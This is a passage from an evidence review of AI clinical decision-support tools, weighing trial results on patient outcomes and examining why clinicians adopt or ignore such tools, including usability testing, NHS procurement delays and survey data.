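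The findings are still encouraging because earlier treatment could plausibly reduce deaths from sepsis and the patients came from several hospitals. To test the effect of TREWS itself, researchers would need to compare similar patients with and without the system, preferably by introducing it to wards or hospitals in random order.

### Benefits and harms in primary care

Naye and colleagues found that AI tools in primary care improved workflow and processes more consistently than patients' health. The best results came from tasks with clear rules, such as screening, referral and filtering alerts. Results were weaker where patients varied a lot or treatment depended on their preferences. But studies of simple tasks mostly measured processes, while those of complex tasks more often measured health, which is harder to change. The difference in results may therefore come partly from what the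 studies measured.

In one study of complex care, Norwegian physiotherapists used a tool that suggests treatments for muscle and joint pain based on similar past patients. According to Jain and colleagues, 55% of patients in each group reported an overall improvement after 12 weeks. A smaller share of patients in the tool group had a meaningful improvement in daily function (60%, compared with 70%), although the gap was smaller than the 15 percentage points the researchers had considered important. The physiotherapists used the tool mainly to support what they already did, so this trial cannot show what would happen if they followed its advice.

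The Dutch antibiotic tool had a better result, although doctors may have used it for only a third of patients. Treatment of urinary infections succeeded in 75% of cases before the tool was introduced and 80% afterwards. The study was not randomised, and Jain and colleagues considered it at serious risk of bias.

In a US trial of a tool for childhood asthma, flare-ups were not clearly less common with the tool (12%, compared with 15% without it). Ceccarelli and colleagues also report that the tool cut the time doctors spent reviewing records from 11.3 to 3.5 minutes. This secondary result looks stronger than it is because, as Jain and colleagues explain, the times were estimates by 28 of the 42 clinicians, who also had to guess how long the work would have taken without the tool.

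Naye and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high in all four experimental studies they reviewed and serious or critical in all seven others. Jain and colleagues gave a milder rating of "some concerns" to each randomised trial they reviewed, including three of those four. Both ratings leave considerable doubt about small benefits.

Safety evidence was even thinner. Only two of the 11 studies in the review by Naye and colleagues planned to measure harm to patients, and four described safeguards. Three reported faults, such as poor images or software errors. None found a serious harm caused by the tool, but some studies were far too small to rule one out. One study of a depression tool had 14 patients, so its finding of no serious harm is compatible with a true rate of almost 20%.

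The studies also mostly looked for side effects and technical faults. A referral missed because a tool had reassured the doctor might not be recorded as either. Naye and colleagues recommend that researchers decide in advance how to look for missed follow-up and delayed diagnosis, and keep monitoring for both during routine use.

### Whether fit with the work explains success

Ceccarelli and colleagues conclude that tools that predict or recommend depend critically on being built into the clinical workflow. They contrast successful trials, such as the pneumonia and serious-illness trials, with those in which clinicians had to respond to an extra alert or risk score. They acknowledge that they drew this conclusion by comparing trials after the fact and that no single trial tested it.

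The comparison leaves out two important successes, the ECG trials. The review groups them with tools that read images or signals, so it excludes them from its analysis of tools that predict or recommend. But both trials tested tools that sent alerts clinicians needed to respond to, and they show that such alerts sometimes work, including when sent by email.

Some of the unsuccessful tools also seemed to be designed to fit clinical work reasonably well. Wright and colleagues put their prompts inside the health record, and at two of the four health systems clinicians could act directly from the prompt. The HPV team built its handouts into the start of the visit, trained clinic staff, sent monthly reports on printing and offered lunches to clinics that met their goals. It had also shortened the patient information after a pilot showed that the printing disrupted work.

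The evidence that tools succeed because they are connected to the patient's record is also weak. Naye and colleagues report positive results for both tools that were fully built into the record. One was the ECG tool for weak hearts. The other hid shingles vaccination reminders that clinicians were likely to ignore, but the review's results show no difference in vaccine orders or in the number of reminders clinicians responded to. That could still be a success, since the aim was to remove useless reminders without losing useful ones, but calling it positive means judging this tool by a different standard from the others.

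Once a trial has succeeded, it is easy to credit the tool's good fit, because almost any tool has features that could count for or against it. If the emails in the serious-illness trial had failed, a reviewer could have blamed their delivery outside the patient's record. The fieldwork in Thailand and China is stronger evidence that poor fit can stop a tool from working, because researchers watched it happen. But the trials suggest that good fit is not enough, especially when the requested action has little effect on health or clinicians already have the information the tool provides.

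The other explanations have the same weakness. The successful alerts tended to recommend a specific step for a small group of high-risk patients, whereas the prompts about missing diagnoses recommended many changes to the record. This difference may have affected the results, but the trials also differed in their patients, diseases and staff. Wright and colleagues could not tell which features of their prompts mattered, because the four health systems differed in too many ways besides prompt design. Jain and colleagues also could not find a common cause for the mixed results in primary care.

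A few trials have randomly assigned different forms of support. In one described by Jain and colleagues, a model searched primary care records for signs of undiagnosed dementia. Used alone, it did not increase new diagnoses (10.3%, compared with 12.4% in usual care). When clinics combined it with a questionnaire for patients, the rate was 15.4%. The questionnaire added new information as well as a new step, so this result does not isolate the effect of fit either.

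A direct test would keep the model the same and randomise only how its output reaches staff. A hospital group could, for example, use the same sepsis score to trigger a pop-up on some wards and a nurse's phone call on others. Researchers would then record what clinicians decided, how soon patients received treatment and how many died.

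## Whether missing evaluation slows adoption

Adoption here means routine, continued use by clinicians. If a lack of testing with users slows the adoption of AI tools, clinicians should use tools less when they haven't been tested with users, because of that lack of testing, and adding the tests should raise use. No published study appears to have directly compared the adoption of similar AI tools with and without human-centred evaluation. The indirect evidence comes from trials that happened to record use, from surveys and interviews, and from one randomised comparison of two alerts. Much of it concerns older, rule-based tools.

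### How often clinicians use decision support

Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, pooled 55 controlled studies of tools that clinicians were free to ignore. The 3,607 clinicians used them in 34.2% of possible cases (95% confidence interval 23.2% to 47.1%). The figure depends on what researchers counted, as about 66% of clinicians used a tool at least once, but they responded to only 26% of individual alerts and similar prompts.

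Another 388 studies met the review's other criteria but did not report use, so only 12.4% of eligible studies reported it. Under a reporting guideline published in 2011, studies should give this figure, but 12% did so up to that year and 13% afterwards. Actual use is probably below 34%, because researchers have more reason to publish a high figure than a low one.

Kouri and colleagues then looked for features that went with higher use. They coded each tool for 52 features, including whether a formal usability evaluation had found it usable and whether a workflow analysis had shown that it was feasible. Neither of these appears in their final statistical model. Two other features did go with clearly higher use:

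- The team had checked that the patient data the tool needed were available and of good quality.
- The team had dealt with other obstacles to the recommended action, such as the cost of a medicine.

The odds of use were about 3.4 times as high for tools whose data the team had checked (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 8.9). If clinicians would otherwise use a tool in 34% of cases, this would raise the figure to about 63% (40% to 82% across the confidence interval). Tools whose information had been pilot-tested for accuracy had lower odds of use, but this difference could be due to chance.

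This is the closest thing to a test of whether clinicians use user-tested tools more, and it doesn't support the idea that they do. The coding should have favoured usability testing, because a tool that did badly in its evaluation counted as not having the feature. But the review compared 52 features across only 58 versions of tools, most of them from before the current generation of AI. Checking the data also overlaps with human-centred evaluation, because clinicians have to type in any data that are missing, as the doctors in Pinggu did.

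### Evidence from AI tools in use

*Real-World Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) covers only tools that hospitals or clinics had introduced. It assessed 494 papers in full and kept 13, nine of which named specific factors that helped or hindered the tool. The search ended in May 2022, and five of the 13 tools did not use machine learning.

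The nine studies identified 16 barriers to adoption and 12 factors that helped. The barriers included algorithms that were hard to interpret, poor data, a bad fit with the workflow, and clinicians who lacked the skills or motivation to use the tool. Half of the helpful factors, but none of the barriers, concerned how the team introduced the tool, for example by asking clinicians what they needed or involving them in the work.

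Early work with clinicians may raise use, but this pattern could also come from how people write about their projects. A team that never consulted its nurses is unlikely to give that as the reason its project failed. The review also probably under-represents abandoned projects, a limitation stated in the paper.

One of the nine studies, by Romero-Brufau and colleagues (2020), surveyed staff in US primary care clinics about an AI-based tool before and after its introduction. The review cites it as evidence that clinicians resist a tool they do not consider much better than their current way of working, and also cites it on the need to avoid disrupting existing work. Because the staff had used the tool, their views are better evidence about adoption than the hopes of people who have only heard of such a tool. But a survey of one tool cannot show whether testing it with users beforehand would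 have changed those views.

Peek and colleagues' review includes a pilot in a Canadian emergency department, where patients answered questions on a tablet and the software summarised their complaint and flagged warning signs. The software did not connect properly to the hospital's other systems, so staff had to print the summary and hand it to the physician, which did not always happen. Physicians found the software good at simple complaints, such as a broken leg, but poor at cases with several problems at once.

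Hospitals have also dropped tools after using them, including the chest sensor at UC Davis Health and the survival model that a heart-pump team used for a year. Only some of these failures were usability problems. Watching the heart-pump team for an afternoon would have shown that staff had to type in the data. Finding that the model's probabilities were wrong required comparing them with patients' outcomes, and judging the sensor required comparing it with the monitors on a working ward.

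### What clinicians say and what they do

Surveys usually find that clinicians favour AI. *Global Adoption, Promotion, Impact, and Deployment of AI in Patient Care*, a worldwide survey of 506 health professionals, found that 92.3% believed AI has a role in patient care. Recorded use is much lower. At Penda Health, clinicians consulted the first version of AI Consult in about a fifth of visits, although almost all the ratings they gave it were positive. A clinician can believe that AI has a role in medicine without needing a particular tool on a given day.

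Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and interviewed 11. Three-quarters said they would trust AI advice about a stable patient on a ward, compared with 47% for a deteriorating patient and 44% for both a critically ill patient and an emergency patient without a diagnosis.

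The interviews complicate this result. Five prescribers who worked through a case of septic shock were sceptical of AI advice on routine first steps, such as initial fluids, but more open to it on harder decisions, such as which drug to use to raise the patient's blood pressure. This pattern fits the conclusions of Sivaraman and colleagues. But the Emory clinicians judged hypothetical patients and mock alerts, so neither the survey nor the interviews show what they would do on a shift.

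The survey also asked what would matter if a hospital introduced such a tool.

| Factor | Rated it highly |
|---|---|
| Does not disrupt the workflow | 91% |
| Improves patient outcomes | 88% |
| Agrees with clinical judgement | 84% |
| Gives clear recommendations | 81% |
| Has an intuitive interface | 75% |
| Comes with training | 70% |

Usability tests and observation on the ward can show whether a tool meets most of these needs, but only a trial can show whether it improves outcomes, the factor with the second-highest share. Of the 22 clinicians who had already used AI at work, 12 named insufficient training as a barrier, 12 named lack of trust, and only seven named disruption to their workflow. These numbers are small, but training, which clinicians rated lowest in advance, was one of the two most common complaints among those with experience.

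Trust may be a result of use as well as a cause of it. Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, reviewed 27 studies. According to HTN's *Systematic review identifies eight key themes influencing healthcare workers’ trust*, the factors that built trust included previous use of the system, training, recommendations from colleagues and seeing the system perform well over time. Developers can provide training before launch, but clinicians can see how a tool performs over time only once they have it. If trust and use reinforce each other, a survey that finds more trust among users than non-users cannot show which came first.

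### Problems that appear later

*A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) sorted 67 hospital studies by how long the tool had been in place. Poor design and a bad fit with the workflow were barriers in every period, from the first months to more than five years after launch. Testing before launch could find these problems, and the review suggests they persist if nobody deals with them early.

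Other problems took time to appear. Concerns about the accuracy of the data behind a recommendation were rare until 7 to 12 months after launch, when clinicians understood the tool better. Reports of delays in care and new kinds of error also came from that period. Changes to other hospital systems disrupted the way staff used a decision-support tool in two cases, one after a year and the other after more than five years, and a usability session before launch would not have caught either problem.

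These differences come from comparing separate studies of different tools, since none of the 67 set out to follow the same users over time. Only 13 of the studies covered tools based on AI alone. Almost half of the evidence comes from the first six months of use, and the reviewers excluded 196 otherwise suitable papers because the papers did not state how long the tool had been in use. No study after the second year of use reported any factor related to the implementation process, such as collecting feedback from users. Hospitals may therefore know less about why clinicians stop using a tool than about why they start.

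### Other causes of slow adoption

Clinicians cannot adopt a tool that has not reached them. In 2023 NHS England, which runs the country's health service, provided £21 million for 66 hospital trusts to introduce AI that helps to read chest X-rays and CT scans. The trusts belonged to 12 regional networks, which chose the products. For *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025), Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and examined 166 documents from 10 of the networks.

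| Step | Planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Signing contracts | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied most closely |
| First use in clinical services | December 2023 | From May 2024 at some sites |
| Use across the 66 trusts | Not stated | 24 trusts by November 2024, 43 by June 2025 |

Several causes added to the delay. Companies that lost a bid queried decisions or threatened legal challenges. The networks could not sign contracts on behalf of their trusts, so each trust either signed its own or joined one that a lead trust had signed. Trusts used different imaging systems, so engineers often had to repeat the work of connecting the AI. Each trust also had its own safety and data-protection forms and would not always accept another's. Staff who were already stretched over the winter had to handle all of this.

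More usability testing by the developers would have solved few of these problems, because most arose before any radiologist had the software. It might have helped slightly. Selection panels struggled with long technical bids that took little account of local systems, and the researchers suggested that a demonstration on the trust's own equipment might help. Dedicated project managers made an important difference where trusts had them. The study ended before it could examine everyday use, so its findings cover why the tools arrived late but not whether radiologists then used them.

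The programme was slow even with central funding, which also shows that money is not the only obstacle. In the United States, where hospitals usually pay for such tools themselves, finance ranks higher as a barrier. Poon, Lemak and colleagues surveyed 43 non-profit health systems in autumn 2024 for *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2025). Each system ranked six barriers to developing or deploying AI, and the table shows how many ranked each barrier first or second.

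| Barrier | Health systems |
|---|---|
| Immature AI tools | 33 (77%) |
| Financial concerns | 20 (47%) |
| Uncertainty about regulation | 17 (40%) |
| Low use by clinicians | 7 (17%) |
| Lack of in-house expertise or technology | 6 (14%) |
| Lack of support from leaders | 3 (7%) |

This is limited evidence against the idea that clinicians' reluctance is the main problem, because the respondents were mostly chief information officers and a barrier that all 43 had placed third would have scored zero. The top answer is also ambiguous. A tool can be immature because its predictions are poor, because it doesn't connect to the patient record, or because nobody has worked out how staff should use it. The survey does not separate these reasons, and only the last is clearly a failure to test with users.

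The effect of liability on adoption is harder to judge. Tun and colleagues' review of trust found it among clinicians' concerns, and *Artificial intelligence in primary care* (Chan, Kirubaharan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 32 studies, also reported it. In the NHS programme, some senior clinicians asked who would be accountable if a condition was missed. But the review of tools already in use found no factors related to laws, policies or cost.

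The paper suggests that the hospitals had settled the question of cost before they started. The same may be true of liability, since a hospital whose lawyers objected would never have introduced the tool. Studies of tools in use are therefore poor at detecting what prevents hospitals from adopting other tools. They are better at detecting usability problems, which could make usability look more important than it is.

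### Trying to raise use through better design

Trinkley, Kroehl and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices*, come closest to testing whether working with users increases a tool's use. They compared two pop-up alerts, neither of which used AI, in 28 primary care clinics at UCHealth, a US health system. Both reminded clinicians to prescribe a suitable beta-blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients with one form of heart failure.

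The researchers randomly assigned clinics to one of two alerts. They designed one with clinicians and patients, then tested its usability with clinicians. The other followed the electronic health record vendor's specifications, with a few corrections.

| | Alert designed with users | Supplier's alert |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 106 | 59 |
| Not dismissed outright | 66 (62%) | 17 (29%) |
| Recommended drug prescribed | 15 (14%) | 0 |
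| Average System Usability Scale score | 65.7 | 53.4 |
| Interviewees who remembered it | 6 of 15 | 0 of 6 |

The researchers stopped the trial early because the supplier's alert had led to no prescriptions, and UCHealth then kept the other alert in all 28 clinics. This is unusually direct evidence of a hospital dropping one design for another.

The 62% and 29%, which the researchers call adoption, are less informative than the prescriptions, because some of the difference may come from the buttons each alert offered. Clinicians could close the supplier's alert with a dismiss button. The other alert had no such button, so clinicians had to order a drug, ask for a reminder later, leave a comment or record that the drug was never appropriate.

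The prescription results are also uncertain. A result of 0 out of 59 is compatible with a true rate of about 5%, and the analysis did not account for similarities between clinicians at the same clinic. The quickest way to close the alert designed with users was to accept it, which prepared a prescription. Two clinicians ordered the drug by accident, although neither patient collected it and the researchers excluded both orders from the 15.

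That default differs from what clinicians say they want. Ten of the 11 people interviewed at Emory preferred a mock alert that asked them to opt in to a change. A developer who followed that preference might build an alert that clinicians liked better but acted on less often. Usability testing has to measure what people do with a tool as well as which version they choose.

The trial also cannot show that the usability testing made the difference. The supplier's alert did not show the patient's pulse or blood pressure, which any clinician needs before prescribing a beta-blocker. It also missed some patients who were taking an unsuitable beta-blocker. Trinkley and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the design decisions needed no local input. If so, a supplier could correct most of the faults once for all its customers, with help from a few heart specialists and a single round of user testing.

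A Dutch tool for general practitioners had less success. Arts, Medlock and colleagues had designed it to avoid problems reported in earlier studies, and it responded in real time without interrupting. Doctors still made little use of it, so the team used a questionnaire and a focus group to find out why (*Acceptance and barriers pertaining to a general practice decision support system*, 2018).

The Dutch result is stronger evidence against relying on design principles than against testing, because avoiding other people's mistakes is not the same as testing with one's own users. It also shows how hard it is to decide how obtrusive a tool should be. An unobtrusive tool is easy to overlook, but the UCHealth pop-up required a response, and clinicians gave some they did not intend.

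At Penda, clinicians also needed coaching and feedback before they resolved more of the redesigned AI Consult's red alerts, although technical improvements may have helped. This and the findings by Kouri and colleagues suggest that testing increases use mainly when someone removes the obstacles found, which may be outside the software.

### Tools that spread quickly

A lack of user testing does not always slow adoption. Some tools, including the first Epic Sepsis Model, have spread fast without published evidence from users. The health systems that Poon and colleagues surveyed had also introduced many tools that those systems did not rate as great successes.

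| Tool | In use in at least some areas | Wider category | High success reported for that category |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for imaging | 90% | Diagnosis | 19% |
| Early detection of sepsis | 67% | Predicting patients' risks | 38% |
| AI note-taking | 60% | Clinical documentation | 53% |

The success figures are managers' opinions. They cover everything in the wider category, and only organisations that had begun work on it. Even so, the most widely installed tool belongs to the category with the lowest reported success. Organisations decide which tools to install, but clinicians may then ignore them.

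AI note-taking software listens to a consultation and drafts the record. It doesn't predict or recommend anything about the patient, so it isn't a decision-support tool, but its spread is a useful comparison. In 2024, all 43 health systems in the survey were at least developing or piloting it, which was true of none of the other 36 uses of AI. Only six had introduced it everywhere, though that number has probably risen since.

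Poon and colleagues link this speed to concern about burnout after the COVID-19 pandemic. Reducing the burden on staff was among the top two goals for 72% of the health systems. The task may also matter. A note-taking tool takes over work clinicians already have to do, while a sepsis alert adds work. A doctor who has just seen the patient can judge a draft note within a minute, but may need months to learn whether a risk score is any good. If this explanation is right, clinicians informally test the usability of these tools every day, and the tools they find usable spread.

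The survey records how many hospitals ran pilots but not what they measured, so it can't show how much user testing came before the wider rollout. In informal testing, users notice the effort a tool saves more easily than the errors it introduces. Chan and colleagues report that AI documentation improved the workflow in primary care but sometimes invented content, left it unclear who had written the note and gave clinicians more to check. A made-up symptom in a fluent note may go unnoticed until another doctor relies on it. Rapid adoption serves the goal of relieving staff, but it is not evidence that the notes are accurate.

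Figures on tools that answer medical questions are less complete. Staff kept using the assistant in Stanford's medical records even though they rejected a third of the answers they rated, which may mean that a wrong answer causes them little trouble or that they don't always recognise one.

AI can also be widely adopted before there is evidence of benefit, as chest X-ray software was in England. LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five NHS trusts, tested AI that flagged abnormal X-rays so that radiologists could read them first. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, reports that radiologists wrote their reports sooner but patients were not diagnosed with cancer significantly faster. The trial did not change the rest of the care pathway, so patients could still wait as long for a scan or an appointment.

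According to Digital Watch's *UK deepens AI adoption in healthcare with new NHS funding*, about half of NHS trusts already use AI for chest X-rays, and the government will spend £20 million to bring it to every trust in England by 2029. The LungIMPACT result does not rule out other benefits, such as fewer missed cancers or less work for radiologists. But a trust that wants faster diagnoses would have to study what happens after the X-ray report, including who books the next scan and how long the patient waits.
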